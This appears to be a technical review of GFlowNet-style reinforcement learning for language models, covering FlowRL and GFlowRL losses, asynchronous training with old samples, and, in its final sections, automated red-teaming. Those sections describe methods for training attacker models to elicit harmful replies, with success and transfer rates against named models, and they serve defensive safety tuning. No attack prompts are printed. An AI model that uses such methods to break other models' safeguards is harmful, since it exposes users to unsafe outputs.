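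As written, Liu and colleagues' clipped loss can lower the probability of wrong answers more strongly than it can raise the probability of correct ones. They set ε_low below ε_high and explain that this leaves more room to raise the probability of correct solutions. But a correct solution that the policy generates too rarely has a negative gap, so the tighter limit, ε_low, applies to it.

The clip may also make β almost irrelevant. The listed clip values are 0.2 and 0.28. If these are the limits on the gap, β = 1 and β = 8 give the same clipped gaps for a prompt where half the responses are correct and the policy is still close to the reference model. The gaps are −0.5 and 0.5 at β = 1, and −4 and 4 at β = 8, but clipping changes both pairs to −0.2 and 0.28. This fits the ablation, where average accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as β went from 1 to 15.

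### GFlowRL's results

The table gives average accuracy on the same six mathematics benchmarks. The two Qwen3 models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Training them is noisier because small numerical differences can change which subnetworks a token goes through.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
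| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5 | 75.8 | did not converge | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.29 | 82.40 | did not converge | 83.35 |

On the largest model, GFlowRL trained for only 30 steps because of limited computing resources, while GRPO trained for 100. GFlowRL was ahead on all six benchmarks, but its average lead was less than one point and there are no error bars. The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, yet each counts as much in the average as OlympiadBench, which has 674. The more important result may be that GFlowRL trained successfully, because FlowRL failed on both Qwen3 models and in a red-teaming experiment.

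The 7B comparison is harder to interpret. Its FlowRL, PPO and GRPO scores match those of Zhu and colleagues to within a few hundredths of a point, so they seem to come from the earlier runs, which used eight responses per prompt. GFlowRL's listed settings include 16 responses per prompt, a penalty for overlong responses and a filter that selects groups by accuracy. The listed sampling settings at test time also differ. Any of these differences could account for part of GFlowRL's five-point lead over FlowRL.

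An appendix compares other ways of handling Z on the same 7B model. ConstantLogZ reached 25.3% and Flow of Reasoning 29.5%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that GFlowRL's gain comes from estimating Z properly. But FlowRL with random noise in place of Z reached 36.2%, well above both, so something other than the estimate of Z must account for most of that difference.

In programming, the 7B model trained with GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 1646, compared with 1549 for FlowRL. At 14B, GFlowRL reached 2048 and FlowRL 1904. DeepCoder, a model trained from the same starting point as the 14B GFlowRL model with a refined version of GRPO, reached 1936. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, two early reasoning models, have ratings of 1891 and 2073. The GFlowRL model was trained for 400 steps and DeepCoder for 600. With 16 attempts at each of 408 problems, the GFlowRL model solved 108 that DeepCoder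 did not, and DeepCoder solved two that the GFlowRL model did not.

### The optimum of a length-normalised loss

Dividing by length stabilises training, but it changes the distribution that the loss aims for. Setting the residual to zero gives

log [π(h | x)/π_ref(h | x)] = T · (β r(h) − log Z)

Without the division, the right side would be β r(h) − log Z. The division multiplies the reward by T, so the effective inverse temperature is Tβ. At β = 8, this is 8,000 for a 1,000-token response and 40,000 for a 5,000-token one. Both exceed the β = 1,000 in the earlier example of a very weak KL penalty.

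Programming tasks can give partial credit for passing some of the tests. If two 5,000-token programs are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.001 higher, that one is e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷, times as likely as the other at the optimum. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the optimum for responses of equal length is practically the reference model restricted to correct answers, as it is when the KL penalty approaches zero.

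Liu and colleagues derive the same equation in their appendix and acknowledge that β becomes Tβ, but they call the resulting bias mild because responses to one prompt have similar lengths. Similar lengths limit the second distortion, a preference for certain lengths, but not the first, the change in inverse temperature. The inverse temperature is still thousands of times higher than the stated β, which makes the target different from the stated one.

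The second distortion can be worked out in an example. Suppose the reference model writes a correct 1,000-token solution with probability 0.2, a correct 3,000-token solution with probability 0.1, and otherwise a wrong answer. The stated target at a high β gives the two kinds of solution probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. At the length-normalised optimum, each kind has its reference probability multiplied by exp(cT), where c = β − log Z. The probabilities must add up to one, and wrong answers have almost none, so

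0.2 · exp(1,000c) + 0.1 · exp(3,000c) = 1

Solving for c gives c ≈ 0.0006, which makes the probabilities 0.37 and 0.63, so the longer solution is now more likely. If it had 1,200 tokens instead of 3,000, the probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, close to the stated target, so the bias is mild when lengths differ by a fifth. The bias is much worse on hard problems. With reference probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 and lengths of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the longer solution has a probability of 0.98.

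Chen and colleagues avoid the first distortion by dividing the logarithm of the whole target by T, including the part that FlowRL leaves undivided. Their optimum is π(h) ∝ R(h) · exp(−λT), with λ learned for each prompt, so only the preference for certain lengths remains. They prove that this distribution is the closest to the target, measured by KL(π ‖ p), among all distributions with the same average length. The divergence is about λ²/2 times the variance of the length, or 0.125 if λ is 0.001 and lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens. In a trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 91% of response pairs had the same order of likelihood as under the exact target.

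Some correction for length seems unavoidable with the power distribution. When Chen and colleagues trained on the exact target, responses quickly became very short, much as Talwar and colleagues found with a base model. Scoring responses by average log-probability per token worked at first, until the model learned to repeat meaningless tokens. With the length-aware loss and no answer labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.2% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 42.4% after GRPO with labels and 39.8% with MCMC power sampling.

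### How close the updates are to GRPO

Neither FlowRL nor GFlowRL gets near its zero-loss solution in practice. To reach it at β = 8, a policy would have to make the average token of a wrong answer about 3,000 times less likely than it is under the reference model. Wrong and right solutions share most of their wording, so a policy can't do this and still write correct solutions. The residuals stay large throughout training, and the updates depend mainly on the reward.

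At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, the batch estimate log Ẑ is just β times the group's average reward r̄. Without clipping, GFlowRL then moves the policy in the direction

(2β/T) · (r(h) − r̄) · ∇log π(h | x)

GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues describe their estimate as structurally analogous to GRPO's baseline. FlowRL is even closer to GRPO, since its r̂ is the same normalised reward.

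The updates differ only as the policy moves away from the reference model, through the term (1/T) log(π/π_ref). If the policy has drifted by 0.02 per token, this term is 0.02, while the reward term in the example above is 4. The term is supposed to make the policy a sampler, but at about half a percent of the reward term, it acts as a very weak KL penalty.

GFlowRL's loss is also close to the Kimi loss, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses with a general baseline in place of log Z. If that baseline is the group's average reward, the two losses differ only in a constant factor, the length normalisation, the clipping, the importance weight and the weak pull towards π_ref. The same formula can thus serve as reward maximisation in small steps or as trajectory balance, depending on whether its reference model is updated along with the policy or stays fixed.

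Liu and colleagues do show that GFlowRL behaves differently from GRPO on an artificial target with three separate peaks in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, GRPO had concentrated on one peak and GFlowRL had spread its samples over several, while FlowRL's samples were still almost uniform, with or without a learned Z. The test involves no long texts, so it doesn't show that this also happens when T is in the thousands. On the mathematics benchmarks with a 7B model, removing clipping lowered GFlowRL's score by 3.9 points, to 37.0%. Clipping, which is not part of distribution matching, therefore accounts for nearly half of GFlowRL's 8.4-point lead over GRPO.

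## Does learning from old samples work in practice?

Generating text takes most of the time in reinforcement learning for reasoning models. A model can train on every token of a finished response at once, but it has to write the response one token at a time. A batch is complete only when its longest response is. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, generating one batch of long responses can take hours on a single graphics processor, while the processors used for training sit idle.

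Suppose one group of processors needs six minutes to generate a batch and a second needs four minutes to train on it. If each group waits for the other, a step takes ten minutes and the second group is idle 60% of the time. If the first group starts the next batch without waiting, a step takes six minutes, but each batch comes from a policy that is about one update old. A response that takes half an hour to generate is about five updates old when finished.

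Most of the saving comes from allowing a short delay. AReaL, an asynchronous training system from 2025, processed 2.1 times as many tokens per second with a permitted lag of one update as with none, 2.8 times as many with a lag of two, and only 3.0 times as many with a lag of sixteen. Common settings also keep the lag short. Prime Intellect's default is two steps, which leaves time to send new weights over the internet, and the example in NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* allows one. To save time, then, a loss only needs to work on slightly outdated samples. Much older samples are useful instead because they preserve good texts that the policy no longer produces.

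### Searchers, a trainer and a shared buffer

Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, built a system called TBA that trains a policy on old samples with trajectory balance. Several searchers, each with a copy of the policy, generate responses and score them. A trainer draws batches from a shared replay buffer and updates the policy. Every k updates, the searchers receive the new weights and the trainer receives the new responses.

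With probability m, the trainer draws from the responses that arrived in the latest exchange, which are at most 2k − 1 updates old. Otherwise it draws from the whole buffer, either uniformly or with a preference for high rewards. Some of these responses may date from the start of training.

TBA estimates Z from a group of responses to the same prompt, usually 20, as the VarGrad loss does. Its update then has a familiar form. Let r̃ be the reward minus the KL penalty for one response:

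r̃(h) = r(h) − (1/β) log [π(h | x)/π_ref(h | x)]

Once the estimate of log Z is in place, the residual of each response is β times the difference between the group's average r̃ and the response's own r̃. For K responses, training therefore moves the policy in the direction

(2β/K) Σ_k [r̃(h_k) − average r̃] ∇log π(h_k | x)

This is a policy-gradient update with the group average as its baseline, much like GRPO's. But it has no importance weight, so the trainer doesn't need the probability that the old policy gave to the response.

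### Speed and quality

Bartoldson and colleagues used TBA to train a one-billion-parameter model that already solved 40.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Three runs, each taking 82 minutes on four A100 processors, reached an average of 54.6%. They report a speedup of nearly 50 times over VinePPO, the only other method with comparable accuracy. VinePPO is an unusually slow baseline because it generates extra continuations to judge individual reasoning steps, and its time of about 69 hours is an estimate from the published time per step. TBA was 1.5 times as fast as an asynchronous version of Online DPO, which applies DPO to pairs of fresh responses, and its accuracy was 1.8% higher.

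The preference-tuning task was to write short summaries of online posts. A separate reward model judged how often the trained model's summaries won a comparison. With Pythia 410M, a small open model, TBA and PPO both won 86% of comparisons, Online DPO won 85%, and RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, won 82%. All four stayed about equally close to the reference model. TBA's advantage was again mainly speed. It trained about five times as fast as asynchronous Online DPO, or 3.8 times as fast with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The speed gap might have been larger with equal software, since the baselines used training optimisations that TBA did not.

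In the red-teaming task, the policy writes prompts that provoke toxic replies from another model. The baseline is a GFlowNet that alternates between generating and training. In the table, processor-hours are training time multiplied by the number of processors, and a higher cosine distance means more varied prompts.

| Policy and method | Processors | Hours | Processor-hours | Cosine distance | Successful prompts (%) |
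|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, synchronous | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6 |
| GPT-2, TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.42 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2, TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 0.49 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, synchronous | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 0.35 | 98.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TBA with larger buffer | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 0.37 | 94.8 |

TBA was about seven times as fast with four or eight times as many processors. For Llama, it used 22% more computation in total. For GPT-2, the smallest set-up used less computation, but its prompts were much less varied, and even using 64 processors made up only part of the difference in variety. The last row combines a larger buffer with a lower m, so the policy learned from more old samples. Its prompts were slightly more varied, but fewer were successful.

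### How old the samples were

The GSM8K result provides little evidence about whether learning from old samples works, because m was 0.95 and k was 2, so at least 95% of the training data was no more than three updates old. Accuracy was better with frequent exchanges and a high m, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that this task is more sensitive to old data than preference tuning. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from two updates to four made training unstable at a KL penalty weight of 0.004, so they raised the weight to 0.005 for that test.

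In preference tuning, k was 10, so even the recent samples could be up to 19 updates old. The win rate was 80% when 40% of the samples were drawn from the whole history of training (m = 0.6) and 82% when half were (m = 0.5), but it fell to 67% when 60% were (m = 0.4). Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that on-policy updates are the most effective, and recommend always mixing in recent samples.

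TBA was also tested on Qwen 2.5 7B against Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. According to BestHub's *Breaking Off‑Policy Shift*, a summary of the paper, a simplified TBA remained stable on MATH problems with a lag of ten steps, while Dr. GRPO's performance oscillated. This is the test closest to current practice, though a lag of ten steps is still far from training on a large store of old responses.

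### Same optimum, different path

An ablation of FlowRL seems to contradict these results. When Zhu and colleagues removed the clipped importance weights from the loss, the 7B model's average on mathematics fell from 35.63% to 26.71%. This is below the average of every reward-maximising method they tested and less than four points above that of the untrained model. The average fell even though the samples were probably not very old. In a similar set-up, Liu and colleagues list batches of 512 split into parts of 64, so the last part of each batch would be seven updates old when used.

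The balance condition holds for samples from any source with full support, but this guarantees only that the correct policy has zero loss. It doesn't determine how training reaches that policy. In the earlier example with three texts, the target probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. B and C are equally rare, so they should rise equally fast. With fresh samples, both logits rise at a rate of 0.22.

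Now suppose the samples come from an older policy that wrote A 20% of the time, B 75% and C 5%. With the correct Z and no importance weights, B's logit rises at a rate of 1.25 while C's falls at 0.04. C is already too rare and becomes rarer, because each step on B takes probability from every other text. Later steps would correct this if the policy could represent the target and training ran long enough. If training stops early, the policy writes B too often and C too rarely. Exact importance weights would restore the rate of 0.22 for both B and C, but would make the updates much noisier.

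Long reasoning runs usually stop early in this sense. They last a few hundred steps, and FlowRL's length-normalised target is practically unreachable, as the previous section explained. The result therefore depends on the path training takes, which depends on where the samples come from.

The estimate of Z also affects the path, though it doesn't change the average update when samples are fresh. With the old samples in the example, replacing the correct Z with a batch estimate makes B rise at 0.42 and C rise at 0.03 instead of falling. *TAPERED OFF-POLICY REINFORCE* (2025) reports a related effect on GSM8K and MATH. The baseline in a policy-gradient update normally reduces noise, but with old samples it also sets the balance between raising good responses and lowering bad ones, and good performance depends on it.

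A poor estimate of Z can even change the optimum. Xu, Lu and colleagues analyse the Kimi loss, which replaces log Z with β times the average reward, r̄. Suppose the old policy is right half the time and β is 2. Multiplying its probabilities by exp(β(r − r̄)) gives values that sum to 1.54 instead of 1, so no policy can bring the loss to zero. They show that minimising the loss then solves a problem with a different penalty, which mixes the KL divergence with another measure of distance, the χ² divergence.

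The size of FlowRL's drop is still surprising, because clipping removes most of the correction for long responses. Liu and colleagues list limits of 0.8 and 1.28, and weights in that range can't turn the off-policy update into the gradient of the KL divergence. The weights may instead help by making correct responses count more than wrong ones. Training tends to make correct responses more likely after the old policy has written them, so their weights rise towards 1.28, while those of wrong responses fall towards 0.8. A correct response can then count up to 1.6 times as much as a wrong one. If this explanation is right, the ablation shows that the relative weight of correct and wrong responses matters, but it is weak evidence about whether trajectory balance needs importance weights in general.

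### Does the batch estimate of Z fail at scale?

Liu and colleagues say that training with the log-variance loss barely improved the starting model, but TBA uses it successfully. The loss comes from *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023), which introduced it after a learned log Z had worked poorly on inputs with very different normalising constants.

Their evidence is hard to interpret because the comparison they refer to has no entry for the log-variance loss. The closest entry is "ConstantLogZ", which scored 25.3%. If the name means that training used one fixed number as log Z, the score is not evidence about TBA's method.

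If it does mean the log-variance loss, the estimate of Z still can't explain the poor result. Write δ̄ for the average residual in a group of K responses. The gradient of the variance is

(2/K) Σ_k (δ_k − δ̄) (∇δ_k − ∇δ̄) = (2/K) Σ_k (δ_k − δ̄) ∇log π(h_k | x)

The term with ∇δ̄ vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero. The right side is also the gradient of trajectory balance when the batch estimate of log Z is held constant, as it is in GFlowRL. GFlowRL computes this estimate with π_old instead of π, but the two policies are identical at the first update on each batch. GFlowRL without clipping reached 37.0% on the same benchmarks, so the gap must come from something else, such as length normalisation or the importance weights.

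The plain loss probably works in TBA partly because the texts are short. Summaries had at most 128 tokens and GSM8K solutions at most 512, while the mathematics experiments with FlowRL and GFlowRL allowed about 8,000. If gradients can grow with the square of the length, as estimated earlier, a response 16 times as long could have a gradient about 250 times as large. The two reports are therefore compatible, and the TBA results on short texts don't show that its loss would work unchanged on long ones.

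### Other remedies for outdated samples

Most asynchronous systems keep the reward-maximising objective and correct or limit the effect of old data. In an early comparison, *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch et al., 2025) found that online DPO was the most robust to old samples of the methods tested, but larger lags still lowered its win rate or moved the policy further from the reference model. Like the pairwise GFlowNet loss, DPO needs no estimate of Z. Bartoldson and colleagues used *Asynchronous RLHF* as their main baseline for preference tuning.

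PPO needs a more careful correction. As *COPC* (2026) explains, the usual objective multiplies each token's estimated benefit by the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the policy that wrote it, then clips this ratio. The ratio corrects for the source of the sample, and clipping it prevents large updates. These two uses conflict when samples are old. For example, if earlier updates raised a good token's probability from 0.10 to 0.15, the ratio is already 1.5 before the next update begins. With an upper limit of 1.2, the token contributes nothing to that update.

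AReaL uses decoupled PPO, which splits the ratio into two factors. The first compares the policy just before the update with the policy that generated the token, and is a fixed weight of 1.5 in this example. The second compares the policy being updated with the policy just before the update, so it starts at 1. Decoupled PPO clips only this second factor. On mathematics and programming tasks, AReaL trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast as synchronous systems, and its final scores were between 0.2 points lower and 1.4 points higher than theirs.

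This correction requires the token's probability under both earlier policies. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that when generators and trainers run on separate systems, the policy version needed for a clean correction may no longer be available. The meaning of the ratio is then ambiguous, however it is clipped. TBA avoids this problem because its loss uses only the current policy, the reference model and the reward.

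Even with the right probabilities, importance weights can be too uneven. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this unevenness with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 100, the batch is equivalent to about four equally weighted responses. The paper's method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and chooses the baseline that minimises noise. Training remained stable with samples 128 steps old.

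Other methods change the weights themselves, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes several. CISPO clips the weight of each token, while GSPO clips a length-normalised weight for the whole response. M2PO excludes tokens with extreme weights until the average squared weight in the batch falls below a limit, and it matched on-policy training with data 256 updates old. The paper's own method, PACE, rejects some responses before they enter training, using the number waiting to set how many to reject and their effective age to choose which to reject first.

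If long responses take longer to generate, rejecting old samples removes long solutions more often than short ones. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore tests its method, a variant of GRPO, both with fixed delays and in a simulated system where a response's age depends on its length.

The lags of 10, 128 and 256 updates are not directly comparable, because the size of an update varies. Bartoldson and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on GSM8K, ten times what Zhu and colleagues used for FlowRL. Ten updates at the higher rate may change a policy as much as a hundred at the lower one. The change in a sample's probability would measure how outdated it is better than the number of updates does.

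## What does automated red-teaming share with these uses?

Automated red-teaming trains one language model, the attacker, to write prompts that draw harmful replies from another, so that developers can fix the failures before anyone exploits them. Like the other uses, it is a search for a hidden text h, in this case the attack prompt, and the evidence about h is that the tested model's reply y was harmful. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) set up the problem this way in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* and applied Hu and colleagues' approach to it.

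A classifier gives each prompt and reply a score s(h, y) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the reply is harmful. If P(y | h) is the tested model's probability of replying y, the posterior over attack prompts is proportional to

R(h) = π_ref(h) · Σ_y P(y | h) · s(h, y)

The first factor is the prior, which favours prompts that read like ordinary language, and the second is the probability of a harmful reply. Zhao and colleagues also treat infilling, red-teaming and the design of useful prompts as sampling from an unnormalised target distribution. The table compares these uses.

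| Task | Hidden text h | Prior | Evidence | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling | Missing middle | Language model, given the beginning | The known ending follows | The same language model |
| Reasoning | Chain of thought | Language model, given the question | The correct answer follows | The same language model, or an answer checker |
| Planning | Sequence of actions | Language model, given the state | The plan reaches the goal | A simulator or program |
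| Red-teaming | Attack prompt | Language model tuned on earlier attack prompts | The tested model's reply is harmful | A classifier |
| Prompt optimisation | Instruction | Language model shown some examples | The target model answers correctly | An answer key |

Planning fits the pattern least well, because the rewards in *Flow of Reasoning* add the prior and the evidence instead of multiplying them. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) is the closest match to infilling, with one exact reply y as the evidence. Its sampler is given y and learns to write prompts h in proportion to P(h) · P(y | h), where both factors come from the tested model.

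### A random and sparse reward

In infilling, the reference model can compute the probability of the ending exactly. In red-teaming, the sum over replies is too large to compute, so the attacker has to learn from the scores of a few random replies. Lee and colleagues draw five replies per prompt and use the target

R(h) = π_ref(h)^β₁ · exp(β₂ · average of log s(h, y))

Their paper gives temperatures of 1.0 for the fluency factor and 0.1 for the harm factor, which correspond to inverse temperatures of β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10.

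Averaging the logarithms suits trajectory balance because the residual is squared, so random noise in log R(h) only adds its variance to the average loss. As in Blackjack, the loss can't reach zero, but the best policy still matches the average log reward. But the noise is large. If half of the replies to a prompt score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the average log score over five replies, multiplied by 10, has a standard deviation of 4.9, so one standard deviation changes R(h) by a factor of more than 100.

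This target also favours reliable attacks much more than the posterior does. Suppose one prompt's replies always score 0.5, while one in five of another prompt's replies scores 0.99 and the rest score 0.01. If both prompts are equally fluent, the posterior gives the first 2.4 times the weight of the second, and the two-temperature target gives it about 10¹³ times the weight. A developer whose model answers millions of people would still want to know about the second prompt.

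Successes are rare at first when the tested model has had safety training. The attacker's starting model, a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on about 3,000 known attack prompts, succeeded with 3.9% of its prompts against Gemma-2b-it and 0.17% against Llama-2-7b-chat. Because R(h) uses the logarithm of a prompt's score, raising the score from 0.01 to 0.1 increases R(h) as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so differences between low-scoring prompts can guide training before any prompt succeeds.

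The classifier is a weak point because it can be wrong in ways that a mathematical answer checker usually isn't. When Lee and colleagues replaced Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, with an older hate-speech classifier, the attacker learned to write prompts that scored highly even though Llama-2-7b-chat refused them.

Red-teaming also differs in what the user wants from the samples. One good middle is enough to complete a story, and one correct solution is enough to answer a mathematics question. But a developer who defends only against the most common type of attack leaves the model open to the others, so variety is more directly useful in red-teaming than in most of the tasks in the table.

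### Why one stage of training was not enough

Against Gemma-2b-it, only 11.6% of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded. Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward was too sparse. If a successful prompt scores 0.9 and a failed one 0.1, the harm factors are 0.35 and 10⁻¹⁰, so an exact sampler would succeed almost every time, even with a prior that succeeds only 3.9% of the time. The low success rate therefore arose because the trained sampler was far from its target distribution. Changing β₂ didn't solve the problem, because across values from 1 to 100 the attacker either lost much of its variety or succeeded too rarely.

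Their solution was to add a second stage, in which a new copy of the starting model learns by supervised training to imitate prompts that the attacker wrote during GFlowNet training. The method uses only prompts that pass thresholds for harm and fluency. This second stage raised the success rate from 11.6% to 85.2%. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the tested model, the first stage took about 42 hours and the second about two.

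The second stage gives every saved prompt equal weight, so the final attacker does not sample in proportion to R. The GFlowNet mainly serves to collect good examples. At the published settings, it would write about 320,000 new prompts and the tested model would write five replies to each, which helps explain why TBA's speed is useful here. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet found 9,021 prompts that passed the thresholds. PPO with a bonus for novel prompts found none, so a second stage would have had no examples to train on.

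The next table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded. All attackers that needed a target model during training used Gemma-2b-it. The last column averages over ten other models, including the three shown.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 5 examples | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
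| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 9.1 |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GFlowNet only | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 | 13.6 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 | 49.7 |

REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, had the highest success rate on Gemma-2b-it because it produced nearly the same prompt every time. That prompt also worked on Mistral but failed on the nine other models. The two-stage GFlowNet attacker succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on those ten models. Without its second stage, the GFlowNet did slightly worse than prompting GPT-2 with five examples, which needs no training.

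In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat also worked on GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues can also reuse the stored prompts to attack a new model. They rescore the prompts using that model's replies and repeat only the second stage, which worked better than using the old attacker unchanged.

### From attacks to defences

The attacks are meant to make models safer, so the main test is how well a model resists attacks after safety tuning, which trains it to refuse them. For each method, Lee and colleagues tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it on 1,024 prompts. The copy tuned on the two-stage attacks was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, while all the other copies remained vulnerable to the two-stage attacks.

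Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, ran a larger version of this test and found that even GFlowNet attackers concentrate on a few easy kinds of attack. To counter this, after each round they train the tested model to refuse the attacks found so far, then restart the attacker from its initial weights with an empty replay buffer. After five rounds, they train a final attacker on the attacks found in all rounds.

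Suppose three kinds of attack have 90%, 9% and 1% of the target probability. Once the tested model refuses the first kind, the other two have 90% and 10%, and once it also refuses the second, the third has all of it. The method helps because real samplers tend to miss kinds of attack with shares as small as 1%. An exact sampler wouldn't strictly need it, since about ten of its first 1,024 prompts would already be of the rarest kind.

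The next table shows defence rates, the percentage of test attacks from the various methods that did not produce a harmful reply. In the first column, each of four small models learned from attacks found against itself. In the second, nine other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters learned from attacks found against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Source of the attacks used for tuning | Same model | Nine other models |
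|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 39.6 | – |
| Prompting with 5 examples | 52.3 | 75.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.8 | 75.6 |
| REINFORCE | 81.5 | 72.7 |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 82.9 | 74.4 |
| GFlowNet, two stages | 91.0 | 76.6 |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7 | 98.6 |

The two-stage GFlowNet beat the simpler methods in the first column, but in the second its prompts were hardly more useful than those from a model prompted with five examples, while Active Attacks kept nearly all its benefit. The periodic tuning added only 6% to the 22.5 hours of GFlowNet training.

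These averages favour whichever method finds the hardest attacks, because a model tuned on those attacks has seen similar ones before the test. Yun and colleagues also compared the two GFlowNet versions directly. Attacks from the new method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model tuned on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while the reverse rate was 0.07%. The paper's headline figure of a more than 400-fold improvement is the ratio of these rates. If each rate comes from three runs of 1,024 prompts, 0.07% is about two successes, so the ratio could easily have been half or twice as large. The difference of 31 percentage points is more reliable.

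A model could also reach a defence rate of 100% by refusing everything. The tuned Qwen model's scores on six general benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly, so it did not do that. But none of those benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks.

Updating the tested model alone may not keep attacks varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker with GRPO and a success-only reward while the defender also learned. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, attack variety had fallen to 61–63% of the untrained attacker's in three runs, although the attacks' success kept rising. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared this with a frozen defender. After twelve iterations, the attacker had kept 89% of its variety against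 the learning defender and 50% against the frozen one. Defender updates delayed the narrowing but did not stop it. Unlike Tava's setups, Active Attacks resets the attacker after each round. This probably matters because Tava found that attacks similar to earlier successes kept a higher success rate even after the defender had changed.

### A less restrictive prior

Multiplying by π_ref(h) keeps prompts fluent, but it also favours what the reference model already tends to write, as in the earlier example with two solution methods. This factor can outweigh the rest of the score. Lee and colleagues give examples of grammatical prompts with almost equal harm scores but log-probabilities of −83 and −26. At β₁ = 1, the prompt at −26 gets about 6 × 10²⁴ times the weight of the other, partly because it is shorter.

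Kwon and colleagues replaced this factor with a pass-or-fail test in Stable-GFlowNet, whose pairwise loss avoids estimating Z. The test averages the log-probabilities of a prompt's least likely tokens under the reference model and gives the prompt no reward if the average is too low. For prompts that pass, the reward depends only on harm. The table shows how many distinct successful attacks they found among 1,024 prompts, counting prompts with very similar meanings as one.

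| Fluency requirement | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum log-probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Changing the fluency requirement raised the number from 14 to 67 with the old loss, and switching to the new loss then raised it to 108. So the choice of target mattered more than the choice of loss, at least in this experiment.

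The zeros in the first row also follow from the target. Classifiers often give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, so a perfect attack has at most five times the weight of a meaningless string. Even an exact sampler would write almost nothing except gibberish, as with the earlier target that left out the reference factor, although Kwon and colleagues describe the attacker as stuck in a local optimum.

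The method also ignores a pair of prompts if their log rewards differ by less than a threshold, because such a small difference may be noise. This need not change the optimum. Suppose three prompts have rewards of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, and training skips the comparison between the first two. Comparing each of them with the third still fixes their probabilities at 9 and 8.5 times the third's. The filter raised the number of distinct attacks from 108 to 121, and the success rate from 82.9% to 92.2%.

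In the main comparison, averaged over three runs, the complete method found 134 distinct attacks with a success rate of 92.6%. Ordinary trajectory balance found 17.7 at 93.8%, and PPO found three at 91.7%. The methods would look about equal if compared only by success rate. The complete method's attacks also succeeded 22.5% of the time against a model tuned on trajectory balance attacks. Trajectory balance attacks succeeded 0.03% of the time against a model tuned on the complete method's attacks, or once in three runs.

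Results on models that the attacker had not trained against were less clear. On Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate was 32% for trajectory balance and 15% for Stable-GFlowNet, but both rates varied widely between runs. Stable-GFlowNet still found 52 distinct attacks, compared with six for trajectory balance. The baselines do not include Active Attacks, so it is unknown whether a better target or a changing one helps more.

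### Another language and a larger method

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-stage method to newer models and extended it to Turkish. The attacker was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the tested model was Gemma 3 4B. In one comparison, the two stages together raised the success rate from 8% to 79%, while the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The comparison does not separate the GFlowNet's contribution from that of the supervised stage, which contributed more in the Gemma-2b-it experiment.

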